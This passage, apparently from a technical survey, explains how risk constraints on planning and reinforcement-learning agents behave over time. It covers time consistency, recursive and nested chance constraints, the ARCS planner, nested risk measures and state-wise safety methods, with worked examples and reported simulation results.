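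The cap limits how often the agent can keep working after a fault. If faults occurred in 10% of runs, the agent could keep working after only half of them, and a planner allowed to randomize would do that. If the agent already had a 3% risk of harm from other causes, only 2% would be left for faults. But the cap does not limit how dangerously the agent may behave after a fault.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, found this behaviour in a simulated dam. The dam starts with 10 units of water and can hold 20. Over 12 periods, its operator sells electricity at prices known in advance while an uncertain amount of water flows in. The operator wants the most revenue, but there must be a 90% chance that the dam ends with at least 10 units. The best policy met this target in 90.3% of 10,000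 simulated runs. In some dry runs, however, the operator abandoned the target, sent as much water as possible through the turbines and let the level fall towards the minimum. Missing the target by one unit counts the same as missing it by ten, so once the operator abandons it, the remaining water is worth more as electricity. Carpentier and colleagues regard this as normal for a probability constraint. A planner with the same kind of cap would treat the loss of a vehicle in the same way, although that is more serious than a low reservoir.

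### Haviv's example and the lottery

A cap set at the start can also be too strict later on. Haviv showed this with an example in a 1996 paper on constrained Markov decision processes, and Chong, Miller and Adaska analyse it in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The example limits the expected share of time that a system spends in bad states, rather than the probability of a single harm, but the arithmetic is the same.

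The limit on total harm probability is 12.5%. From the starting state, the system has a 50% chance of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever anyone does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent makes its only decision. If the agent takes action a, it earns $10 per step and the system spends little time in bad states, while action b earns $20 per step and the system spends 10% of its time in bad states.

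At y, b is the better choice because its reward is twice as large and 10% is below the limit. But when calculated from the start, b gives an expected share of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to choose a. An agent at y therefore has to turn down an acceptable risk because of the 20% outcome, which it already knows it has avoided.

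Chong and colleagues derive the limit that effectively applies at a later state. Let p be the probability of reaching the state, and let r′ be the average risk in all the other cases. The other cases use (1 − p)r′ of the original limit D, and what remains applies to a situation that arises with probability p. The limit at the later state is therefore

(D − (1 − p)r′) / p.

In Haviv's example, the effective limit at y is (12.5% − 0.5 × 20%)/0.5, or 5%. This is less than half the original limit, and it rules out b.

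When the other cases are safer than the limit requires, the limit at the later state rises instead. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a small chance of winning the lottery. After losing, the person can buy a yacht and be broke 40% of the time, or do without it and be broke 20% of the time. After winning, the person can save the money or squander it. Since losing is far more likely, the person has to do without the yacht after a loss, which leaves 10 percentage points of the 30% limit unused.

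If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the limit after a win is (30% − 0.99 × 20%)/0.01, or 1,020%. A limit above 100% rules nothing out, so the winner may squander everything. Chong and colleagues state this result for any win less likely than 1 in 11, although their formula already gives a limit of 100% at 1 in 8. The winner has this freedom only because winning was so unlikely, not because of the money.

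### Time consistency

In both examples, an agent that applied the original limit again later would no longer choose the policy that was best at the start. The problem is therefore not time-consistent by the definition Carpentier and colleagues gave in 2010. Haviv's example also fails Shapiro's 2009 version of the requirement, quoted by Chong and colleagues, that the best decision in any state should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen.

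Maximizing expected reward without a cap passes them, as does purely minimizing total harm probability, because the best action in a state then depends only on that state. Carpentier and colleagues show in their 2010 paper why a probability constraint changes this. The constraint depends on the probabilities of all the states the system might be in, but an agent that replans later knows its current state and has discarded the others. If it keeps the same cap, it is solving a different problem. Carpentier and colleagues call it naive to carry the cap over unchanged, since the agent's view of the constraint may change over time.

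In the dam simulation, the original policy reached the final target in 83.3% of runs when it took over after three periods with only 5 units of water in the dam. An operator who still required 90% at that point would have to replace the policy.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Haviv saw it as a violation of Bellman's principle and blamed the form of the constraint. Under this principle, the basis of most sequential planning, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. Chong and colleagues reply that the principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. They prove, under standard optimality conditions, that the original policy is still optimal at a later state when the effective limit from the formula above replaces the original limit. At every state it can reach, the policy also trades reward against risk at the rate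 fixed at the start, and only the amount of risk it takes differs.

That answer explains the policy but does not justify it, as Chong and colleagues concede. They consider it legitimate to object that a limit should not change because of what happened in the past, and they present the lottery as further evidence that the problem lies in the form of the constraint.

Haviv proposed a sample-path constraint, which must hold in every run (strictly, with probability one), not only on average. This solves the lottery problem, because a winner who squandered the money would break the limit in that run. However, Haviv pointed out that no policy can satisfy the constraint in his original example, since half of all runs enter the region where the process spends 20% of its time in bad states.

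For irreversible harm, a sample-path constraint is stricter still. A system can spend 10% of its time in bad states in every run, but a single run either contains irreversible harm or doesn't, so requiring "at most 5% harm" in each run means that harm may never happen. The nearest workable equivalent is a limit on conditional risk after every history, like the one Ho and colleagues' recursively constrained planner imposes on the rover in the cave.

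As an alternative, Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, they would apply the 12.5% limit separately to the regions that follow a and b, and exempt the region that the agent cannot avoid. The agent then chooses b, both from the start and from y. This rule is reasonable for judging the agent's decision, but it no longer guarantees the limit for the whole system, whose expected share of time in bad states rises to 15%. It is also harder to apply when an agent's earlier choices determine which dangers it can no longer avoid. If the agent could influence the chance of entering the bad region at the start, exempting that region would leave out the agent's most important decision.

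### Adding the remaining risk to the state

A planner can restore time consistency without changing the constraint by giving the policy more information. The 2010 paper adds the entire probability distribution of the state. This works in theory, but the paper describes the resulting equations as intractable, because a distribution generally cannot be described by a fixed, finite list of numbers.

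The method in the 2022 paper tracks only one extra number for each constraint. For a cap D on the probability of harm, this number, z, is the probability of harm that the policy is still allowed, and it starts at D. At every step, the planner chooses a new z for each possible next outcome, and the average of the new values must equal the old one. At the end of the run, harm is allowed only if z has reached 100%. The averaging rule mirrors the tower property of conditional risk, and it turns a condition on the average over all runs into one that the planner can check in each run. Standard backward calculation then gives the best action for every combination of state and z, and the policy never needs revising.

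In the fault example, z starts at 5%. The planner raises z to 100% if the fault occurs and lowers it to zero if it doesn't. The average is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 0%, or 5%, as the rule requires. After a fault, the agent is therefore allowed to keep working as before, even though it is certain to cause harm. Carpentier and colleagues prove that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original one, so enlarging the state can't make the best policy safer. It only ensures that the agent keeps to its original plan for which risks to take.

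When run from the start of the dam simulation, the policy with the enlarged state performed almost the same as the original, meeting the target in 89.6% of runs. When it instead took over after three periods, with 5 units of water and the failure allowance reset to 10%, it met the target in 90.2% of runs, compared with 83.3% for the original policy, and earned about 5% less. Its higher reliability came from resetting the allowance. In a run continued from the beginning, the allowance z would have had whatever value the plan had assigned to that situation, and in a very dry run that value could permit failure.

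The method also makes planning harder. The dam problem goes from one state variable to two, and each further constraint adds another. At every step the planner has to choose an action and, for each possible outcome, a new value of z. The proof assumes that the random disturbances are independent from one step to the next and take finitely many values.

### Learning a policy under a chance constraint

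All of these methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to estimate them or learn a policy directly from experience. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms that use sampled runs to adjust the policy and the weight on the constraint together. They limit the probability that a run's total cost reaches a threshold, and they include the cost so far in the state. The algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, which no small change would improve.

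Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, also limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, and they track how much more cost can be added before the run exceeds it. They prove how much data is enough to find a nearly optimal policy that satisfies this limit. Their algorithm samples what follows each action in each state and works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the samples. For each candidate policy, it then calculates the highest probability of exceeding the threshold under any of those transition probabilities. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay within the limit even in this worst case. The algorithm evaluates every policy with the same samples, so it does not have to collect data for each one separately.

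Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is proportional to

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²).

Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward, and γ is the discount factor, which is closer to 1 the more the agent values the distant future. The safety margin is ρ, and the algorithm's reward is compared with that of the best policy whose probability of breaking the threshold is at least ρ below the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm of this kind can succeed with substantially fewer samples.

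They tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with a battery, limiting the probability of exceeding a threshold for overloaded lines to 15%. With 5,000 samples per pair, it found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. For comparison, they limited the expected overload to 15% of the threshold, which by Markov's inequality also keeps the probability at or below 15%. This method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with perfect knowledge of the grid its reward was about 0.2% lower. The gap arises because overloads build up over a run. For a single irreversible harm with a cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability, so the two limits are equivalent.

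The guarantee covers only policies that do not randomize. It assumes that each action has a small, known maximum number of possible outcomes and that some solver can find the best certified policy, however long that takes. A second algorithm learns randomized policies without estimating transition probabilities. It checks its result on new runs and may report that it could not confirm a safe policy.

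Tracking the remaining cost does not prevent certain harm in unlikely situations either. When harm is irreversible, the remaining cost shows only whether harm has already happened. Lu and Yi still apply the limit to the probability of harm judged at the start. In the fault example, their algorithm would normally reject the policy of always continuing to work, because a risk of exactly 5% leaves no safety margin below the cap. But if faults occurred in only 4% of runs, the algorithm could, with enough samples, learn a policy that keeps working after every fault.

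## Nested chance constraints, which limit risk again at every point

In the fault example, an agent under a 5% cap on total harm probability keeps working after a fault, even though doing so is certain to cause harm. Applying the same limit again after the fault would force it to shut down.

A nested chance constraint applies a limit in this way at every point in the run. It requires that

Pr(T ≤ N | hₜ, π) ≤ c(hₜ)

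for every harm-free history hₜ that the policy π can reach, where c(hₜ) is the limit that applies after that history. If c(hₜ) is the same number everywhere, the constraint is a risk ceiling. Other planners treat the limit as a budget and lower it by the risk the agent has already taken. A further approach, which comes from finance, replaces the probability of harm with a more cautious measure of risk and calculates it afresh at each branching point.

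### A fixed ceiling after every history

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected cost of the rest of the run after every history the policy can reach. Each state has its own threshold, so a designer can set a stricter limit where a robot enters a narrow passage near people. If harm has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the conditional risk, except that Gan and Mandal discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, harm 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as harm now. A limit on discounted cost is therefore weaker than the same limit on conditional risk.

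Under this constraint, the best policy may have to depend on how the agent reached its present state. Suppose two roads lead to a junction, one with a 5% risk of harm and the other safe. From the junction, the agent can take a profitable shortcut with a 10% risk, and the ceiling is 10% everywhere. An agent that came by the safe road may take the shortcut. If an agent on the risky road planned to take it too, its conditional risk at the beginning of that road would be 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%, above the ceiling. A policy that depends only on the present state must treat both agents the same way at the junction, so it has to avoid the shortcut in both cases.

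Gan and Mandal prove that finding, or even approximating, the best policy that depends only on the present state is NP-hard. But their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

For each state, the algorithm keeps a set of pairs, each an expected reward and an expected cost that some policy might achieve from there. At first the sets contain every pair in the possible range. The algorithm then removes a pair if its cost is above the state's threshold, or if no choice of actions could produce it from the pairs remaining in the next states. Each removal can make other pairs unachievable, so the algorithm repeats this until nothing changes. The agent starts with the highest-reward pair in its starting state. After every step, it switches to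 the pair that the algorithm assigns to the state it has just reached, which is all it needs to remember about its history.

To keep the calculation manageable, the algorithm rounds the pairs to a grid. The resulting policy can exceed each threshold by a small amount δ that the designer chooses. A designer who needs the limits to hold exactly can lower the thresholds by δ in advance. If the set for some state is empty, no policy can meet the original limits from that state.

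### The rover in the cave

Ho and colleagues use a shrinking budget for agents that cannot observe the state directly. In their example, a rover can choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A brings the larger reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, which has a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's expected cost may be at most 5.

A standard planner applies this limit only at the start, and its best policy is to take tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. The expected cost rises to 8 if the sensor reports rocks and falls to 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is 5 and the policy meets the limit. In half of all runs, however, the rover takes tunnel A after a report of rocks, at an expected cost of 8, when it could have taken tunnel B. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and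 attribute it to the form of the constraint, not to any particular algorithm. It doesn't depend on randomizing either, since this rover never randomizes.

Their alternative, the recursively constrained partially observable Markov decision process, gives the agent an allowance d that it carries through the run:

d(h₀) = ĉ

d(hₜ₊₁) = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

Here ĉ is the original limit, C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of action aₜ given the agent's belief bₜ, and γ is the discount factor. Dividing by γ only converts the allowance into the units of the next step. Ho and colleagues call a policy admissible if, after every history it can reach, the expected cost of the rest of the run is at most the allowance d(hₜ). With no discounting, the rover has incurred no cost by the time it reads its sensor, so its allowance is still 5. It may not enter tunnel A, because the expected cost there is 8.

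The allowance that Carpentier and colleagues add to the state can rise after bad luck, because only its average has to stay the same. In the recursive version, the allowance falls by the expected cost of each action, whatever the agent observes afterwards, so low costs in lucky runs cannot make up for high costs in unlucky ones.

The rover can still damage its wheels. If the sensor wrongly reports clear ground, an admissible policy may send the rover over rocks, because the constraint limits expected cost given the information the rover has. Ho and colleagues chose this as a compromise, since a rule against any possible damage would be too restrictive for an agent that is never certain of its surroundings.

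They prove that if any admissible policy exists, at least one of the best admissible policies never randomizes. If an agent chooses randomly between two actions, its history then includes the action it took, and the constraint applies separately to each of the two possible histories. Each action must therefore be admissible by itself, and the agent loses nothing by always taking the one with the higher expected reward. This rules out random mixtures like the one in the Mars landing problem. Gan and Mandal instead apply their limit before the random choice of action. In their model, an agent with a 10% limit could flip a coin between a safe action and one with a 15% immediate risk.

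The recursive constraint also restores Bellman's principle, as long as the state includes both the belief and the remaining allowance. A planner can therefore work backwards, choosing at each point the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost fits the allowance. Ho and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation converges to the best achievable reward if the initial cost estimates correctly identify which situations have an admissible continuation.

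### The ARCS algorithm and its tests

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search), builds a tree of possible histories. It first computes a policy with nearly the lowest possible expected cost, which serves as a fallback wherever the tree ends. For each history in the tree, it stores the belief, the allowance, and upper and lower bounds on future reward and cost. It then repeats three steps:

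- It extends the tree, half the time by following promising actions and half the time at random.
- It updates the bounds from the end of each sampled history back to the start.
- It removes histories whose lowest possible cost exceeds the allowance, actions that could lead to such histories, and actions that are certain to earn less than an admissible alternative.

Because the tree is finite but the constraint has to hold forever, ARCS calculates at the end of each branch how long the allowance would last if the fallback policy always incurred its highest one-step cost. With an allowance of 1, a highest cost of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, the allowance lasts at least 13 steps. ARCS stops when it can guarantee that the whole policy it returns is admissible indefinitely and has a reward within a chosen distance of the best possible. The calculation is cautious, so the search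 may never end on some problems.

Ho and colleagues tested ARCS on Tunnels, a larger version of the cave with three tunnels. The first has a reward of 2 and an 80% chance of rocks, the second a reward of 1.5 and a 40% chance, and the third a reward of 0.5 and no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 1. They compared ARCS with CGCP, a standard planner that applies the limit only at the start, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step using the current belief and remaining allowance. The table gives the average reward in several test problems, with the share of runs that violated the recursive constraint in brackets. In RockSample, a common test problem, a rover explores a grid and collects rocks of uncertain value.

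| Problem | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |

A violation here means that the remaining allowance fell below zero. CGCP wasn't required to prevent this, because its limit applied only to the expected cost at the start. In Tunnels, its average cost of 1.01 met that limit to within sampling error. The violation rates therefore measure how often a policy that satisfies the ordinary constraint violates the recursive one. They don't show that CGCP failed to meet its own limit, or that half of its runs ended in harm.

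The loss of reward under the stricter constraint varied widely. In Tunnels, ARCS never used the first tunnel and earned 36% less than CGCP, with an average cost of 0.44. In RockSample, it earned only 2% less with seven rocks but 39% less with eight. Some of that gap may come from the search rather than the constraint, because each planner had only 300 seconds and ARCS scales poorly. It treats the same belief with two different allowances as separate situations, so it has more to search. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 15.3 on the seven-rock problem after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for CGCP.

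Replanning did not solve the problem. In the simplified cave, the rover can avoid the tunnels at the start for a reward of 10, or approach them for a possible reward of 12. CGCP approaches them because its initial plan is to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. If the sensor reports rocks, however, the new plan turns away from tunnel A, and the average reward falls to 6.12. Avoiding the tunnels from the start, as ARCS does, would have earned more.

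*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) describes the same mismatch in robots that replan as they go. A planner that applies the constraint only to the present situation mispredicts the robot's behaviour, because later planning sessions will apply the constraint again. The paper's planner removes dangerous actions throughout its search tree, not only at the first step, and also removes their effect on its estimates. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search averages over every action it has tried, so actions the robot will never take can distort the estimated value of an earlier choice. In the paper's simulations, the new planner found safer actions than the comparison method even after very little search, and these actions also brought more reward.

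### Renewed and shrinking budgets

An agent that replans can also take more risk than the original limit allowed. Suppose it has a 10% limit and takes a gamble with a 6% risk of harm. If it survives and plans again with a new 10% limit, it may choose a continuation that uses all of it. The total harm probability is then

6% + 0.94 × 10% = 15.4%.

Each plan met the limit when the agent made it, but the agent's behaviour as a whole did not. The total risk grows each time the agent gets a new allowance. If the agent uses a full 10% allowance ten times in a row, its chance of causing harm is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

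This is consistent with the earlier result that a 10% ceiling keeps the total at or below 10%, because that result applies to a single policy covering the whole run, including whatever the agent will decide when it replans. If the agent will accept a 10% risk after the gamble, its conditional risk before the gamble is 15.4%, so the ceiling rules out the gamble. The total can exceed 10% only when the planner wrongly assumes that the agent will stick to its current plan.

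With a shrinking budget, the agent has 4% left after the gamble, so its total harm probability is at most 6% + 0.94 × 4%, or 9.76%. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the agent makes its later choice only in the 94% of runs where the gamble causes no harm. It could accept a further risk of 4%/0.94, or about 4.26%, and still have a total of 10%. Chong and colleagues' formula for the effective limit at a later state also gives about 4.26%.

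Shrinking the budget as the agent acts is not enough if the planner limits only the average cost from its present situation. The replanning version of CGCP carried the correct budget forward but still violated the recursive constraint in 31% of its runs in Tunnels. Each new plan kept the average cost within the budget, but it could still lead to a sensor reading after which every option exceeded the budget. ARCS avoids this by applying the constraint to every later reading before the agent acts.

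One argument for renewing the limit is that an agent that has survived a gamble cannot undo the risk it took. Under a shrinking budget, two agents in identical situations can face different limits because one of them took more risk earlier. An agent that has used its whole budget is not allowed to take any further risk, however small the risk or large the benefit. Past risk has to count if an overseer wants to know how often whole runs end in harm, but it does not have to count if the limit is meant to keep the agent out of situations that are dangerous from then on.

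### When no action meets the limit

After bad luck, an agent may find that every available action breaks the limit. If the agent on Route 2 reaches the bridge, its conditional risk is 50% and no choice can lower it to 10%. The planning problem is then infeasible. A planner with a nested constraint tries to prevent this by rejecting any action that could lead there. ARCS removes an action if any observation that could follow it, however unlikely, leaves no admissible continuation.

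This precaution does not always work. Fiacchini and colleagues study control systems with disturbances of unlimited size, such as normally distributed noise. These systems almost surely leave any bounded region eventually, so no controller can guarantee that it will always be able to meet its constraints. If every action has a small chance of leading to an infeasible state, a strict nested constraint rejects them all, even at the start.

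When no action meets the risk limit, the agent still has to act, and one option is to minimize the remaining risk. On the bridge, this means crossing by the rope if that is safer. ARCS follows a similar rule for costs, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost when none fits the allowance.

Another answer is to relax the limit by as little as possible. If the limit is a risk ceiling, this is equivalent to minimizing risk, because the smallest workable increase raises the ceiling to the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, and only a policy with that risk will satisfy it. The two answers differ when the planner relaxes something else. Fiacchini and colleagues normally keep the required probability fixed and enlarge the permitted region. Their controller multiplies the limits on the system's state and control inputs by two factors of at least one, and a large penalty on the bigger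 factor keeps both close to one. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected factors return to one over time, so the system eventually goes back to its original limits.

Their simulation shows that the designer still has to decide which limit the system may break. A vehicle-like system starts at the edge of its permitted region, moving fast, and a conventional controller has no feasible plan. When the new controller could apply any amount of force at the first step, it broke the force limit in all 1,000 runs, but the system stayed within its permitted region from the next step on. When the force at the first step was strictly limited, the system was outside that region for the first four steps in every run, and the average penalty for speed, force and distance from the target was about 55% higher.

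Fiacchini and colleagues compared their method with a controller that plans from a predicted state whenever the measured one is infeasible. From a starting point well inside the limits, the two performed almost identically. Near the edge of the feasible region, their method's average cost was 23% lower. They also point out that the older controller is inconsistent, because it initially requires a feasible plan from the measured state but later accepts measured states it would have rejected at the start.

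A planner must not assume in advance that the ceiling will be relaxed. Otherwise, an agent with a 10% ceiling could take Route 2, because its risk at the start is only 5% and the ceiling would rise to 50% if it had to cross the bridge. The nested constraint would then have no effect. Relaxation is safe only in situations that the agent could not have avoided or that its model did not predict.

### Nested risk measures

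The constraints so far take the transition probabilities as given, but small errors in them at each step can add up to a large error over the run. *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control* (Sopasakis, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2019) addresses this with nested risk measures. A common choice is the average value-at-risk, which is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. It ranges from the worst possible cost when α is 0 to the ordinary average when α is 1. It also equals the highest expected cost under any probabilities that are at most 1/α times the estimated ones. For harm with probability p and a cost of 1, it is p/α, capped at 1.

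The planner represents the future as a scenario tree, which branches wherever chance affects what happens next. A stage-wise constraint applies the risk measure once to all possible outcomes at a given step, while a nested constraint applies it at every branching point, working backwards from the end of the tree.

In their example, a cost of 100 arises only if an event with an estimated probability of 20% happens four times in a row. The chance of this is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. With α = 0.8, the stage-wise risk is (0.0016 / 0.8) × 100, or 0.2. The nested calculation raises the probability from 20% to 25% at each of the four steps, which gives 0.25^4 × 100, or about 0.39. If the event's true probability is 25%, 0.39 is the correct expected cost, and the stage-wise figure is about half that.

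Sopasakis and colleagues note that neither kind of constraint implies the other. With a limit of 0.3, their example passes the stage-wise test and fails the nested one. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a coin flip leads either to a certain cost of 9 or to a 10% chance of a cost of 10, and α is 0.5. The worst half of all outcomes consists of the 5% that cost 10 and the 45% that cost 9, so the stage-wise risk is 9.1. The nested calculation first replaces the second branch with its own risk, which is 2. The worst half is then the branch that costs 9, so the nested risk is 9. With a limit of 9.05, this example would pass the nested test and fail the stage-wise one.

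A nested risk measure can change which of two policies looks safer. With α = 0.5, the calculation doubles each chance of something going wrong, up to 100%. On Route 1, the risk at each step rises from 1% to 2%, and the total rises from 9.6% to 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. On Route 2, the chance of having to cross the bridge rises to 20% and the chance that it collapses rises to 100%, so the total rises from 5% to 20%. Route 2 is now riskier because harm there depends on two uncertain estimates and the calculation doubles both.

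In this work, "nested" describes how the planner calculates risk, and the limit may still apply only at the start. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for problems such as steering a Mars rover over slopes that maps show only imprecisely. Its risk measures are time-consistent, which means that if two plans have the same costs up to some later time and the first will be at least as good from then on, the first is at least as good now. The constrained problem as a whole can still lack this property. When the measure is the ordinary average, the problem becomes a standard constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent may follow a policy that makes harm certain after an unlikely fault. A more cautious measure rules out some of these policies but not all. With α = 0.5 and a 5% cap, the agent could no longer keep working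 after a fault that occurs in 5% of runs, because the calculated risk would be 10%, but it could if the fault occurred in 2% of runs.

*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) applies nested risk to a self-driving vehicle that meets a human driver at a crossing. Both vehicles start 15 metres away at 20 kilometres an hour. At each step the human either brakes or drives on, with a probability that depends on how soon each vehicle will reach the crossing. The planner estimates this probability from data. At each branching point, it uses the worst probability distribution among those close enough to the estimate. The calculated risk of coming within a safety distance of the other vehicle may be at most 10%.

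They compared this with a planner that allows for everything the human might do, however unlikely, and with one that knows the true probabilities.

| Planner | Vehicle crosses first | Safety distance violated | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for every possibility | 1.7% | 0% | 188.6 |
| Nested risk, 1,000 samples | 50.0% | about 0% | 45.3 |
| Nested risk, 1 million samples | 50.3% | 0.12% | 30.5 |
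| Nested risk, 1 billion samples | 55.9% | 1.22% | 24.4 |
| Knows the true probabilities | 58.8% | 2.92% | 18.9 |

With only 1,000 samples, the nested planner avoided most of the performance loss that comes from preparing for every possibility. Further improvement was slow, and Börve and colleagues suspect that their error bounds are too conservative. Even when given the true probabilities, the planner stayed well below the 10% cap, partly because it overestimates the total risk by adding up the risks at different points in the tree.

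The cap applies only at the root of the tree, so the planner may still accept a much higher risk in the branches where the human drives on. In the simulations, the vehicle followed a single plan for all six seconds. Börve and colleagues leave to future work the question of when a vehicle that replans every second will always have a plan that meets the cap.

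## State-wise safety in reinforcement learning

Börve and colleagues' planner estimates how the other driver will behave and then searches for a plan that meets its risk cap. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without a model for making such estimates, so it can break a safety limit while learning. The most common limit applies to expected cumulative cost, so a single run can exceed it as long as the average does not.

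Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget for the average cost per run is 25. A policy meets the budget if every run contains 25 unsafe steps, but also if one run in ten contains 250 and the others contain none. For a single irreversible harm, such a budget is the same as a planner's cap on total harm probability, and it has the same weakness in unlikely situations.

### Limits on averages, runs and states

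Expected cost is popular because cost adds up over a run as reward does, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize reward minus a multiple of the cost. Wachi and colleagues compare this formulation with six others. In the table, "almost surely" means with probability one.

| Formulation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | The average total cost of a run is within the limit |
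| Expected unsafe visits | The average number of unsafe steps in a run is within the limit |
| Probability over the run | The chance that a run contains any unsafe step is within the limit |
| Expected cost at each step | At each step, the cost averaged over runs is within that step's limit |
| Total cost, almost surely | The total cost is within the limit in every run |
| Cost at each step, almost surely | Every step of every run is within one fixed limit |
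| Cost at each step, changing limit | Every step of every run is within that step's own limit |

A limit on the probability of at least one unsafe step during a run caps total harm probability. This probability is hard to optimize directly, so designers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is never smaller. A limit on the expected cost at each step is still an average over runs. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.1 means that one run in ten may be unsafe at any given step.

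Only the three "almost surely" formulations apply to each run separately. Zhao and colleagues build their state-wise constrained Markov decision process on the strictest kind. It requires that

C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w

at every step of every run the policy can produce, where C is the cost of moving from one state to the next and w is the limit. Good behaviour at one step cannot offset a violation at another. The version with changing limits covers cases such as a speed limit that varies along a road. It can also express a budget for a whole run, if the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget.

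### Safe states and feasible states

A state can satisfy every safety condition now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres from the wall, the car has not hit anything, but no action can prevent a crash. At 30 metres, it can still stop if it brakes within the next 5 metres.

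Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, separate the two ideas. Their safe set contains the states that currently violate no constraint. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy will, with probability one, never violate a constraint. The car at 20 metres is in the safe set but not in any policy's feasible set. At 30 metres, it is in the feasible set of a policy that brakes in time but not of one that never brakes. Pandya and colleagues instead use "safe set" for the states from which at least one policy avoids failure permanently.

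A policy's feasible set consists of the safe states where its conditional risk is zero. If the system and the policy are both deterministic, the rest of the run is fixed, so the conditional risk is either 0% or 100%. Every risk ceiling below 100% then allows the same states, and respecting it means staying inside the feasible set. With random outcomes, a state-wise constraint corresponds to a ceiling of zero. The starting state is outside the feasible set for Route 2, which has a 5% chance of harm, and also for Route 1, so no policy can satisfy the constraint from there.

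To stay inside the feasible set, a learning agent needs warning before a violation. Hao and colleagues use a function that measures how near a violation is. In its simplest form, with a deterministic policy, its value is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.90 if the violation is 10 steps away, 0.37 if it is 100 steps away, and zero if there is never a violation. If outcomes are random, the average of γᴺ approaches the conditional risk as γ approaches one.

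Their algorithm uses a graded version of this function, which also reflects how severe the violations are. It calculates one change to the policy that would increase reward and another that would reduce risk. When the two conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other and combines the rest. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations and small enough steps, every update improves both reward and safety. In an emergency-braking problem with a known best solution, the trained policy stayed feasible from every state they tested and fell an average of 1.05% short of the optimum. The other constrained methods either fell further short or broke the constraint.

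Such a result concerns the finished policy. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for state-wise safety only after training converges from methods that require every intermediate policy to be safe. The first group can explore freely but may cause violations during training. The second group either restricts the agent to behaviour the designer already knows is safe, or starts from a safe policy and expands it only when there is enough evidence. Both options make exploration more cautious, and restricting the agent to known safe behaviour also requires a lot of prior knowledge. The difference matters little in a simulator, but a robot that learns in the real world can cause irreversible harm before it has learned to avoid it.

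### A separate penalty for each state

Lagrangian methods, which penalize cost through an adjustable multiplier λ, usually apply the same λ in every state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, this tends to make the agent too cautious in safe areas and still unsafe in dangerous ones. A state-wise constraint needs a separate multiplier for every state. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so some algorithms train a neural network to output the multiplier for each state.

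These networks are often unstable in training. The penalty rises only after the policy has become unsafe, then overshoots and makes the policy too cautious. Neural networks also generalize between similar states, so a higher penalty at a hazard can spread to safe states nearby. When the policy changes and the agent stops visiting a hazard, the network may lose the penalty it learned there.

The paper's method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately instead of waiting for the multiplier to catch up. It also calculates a target for the multiplier in each state,

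max{λ(x) + ρF(x), 0},

and trains the network to reproduce these targets. Here F(x) is the predicted violation from state x onwards and ρ is the strength of the penalty. If the multiplier is 2, ρ is 5 and the predicted violation is 0.3, the new target is 3.5.

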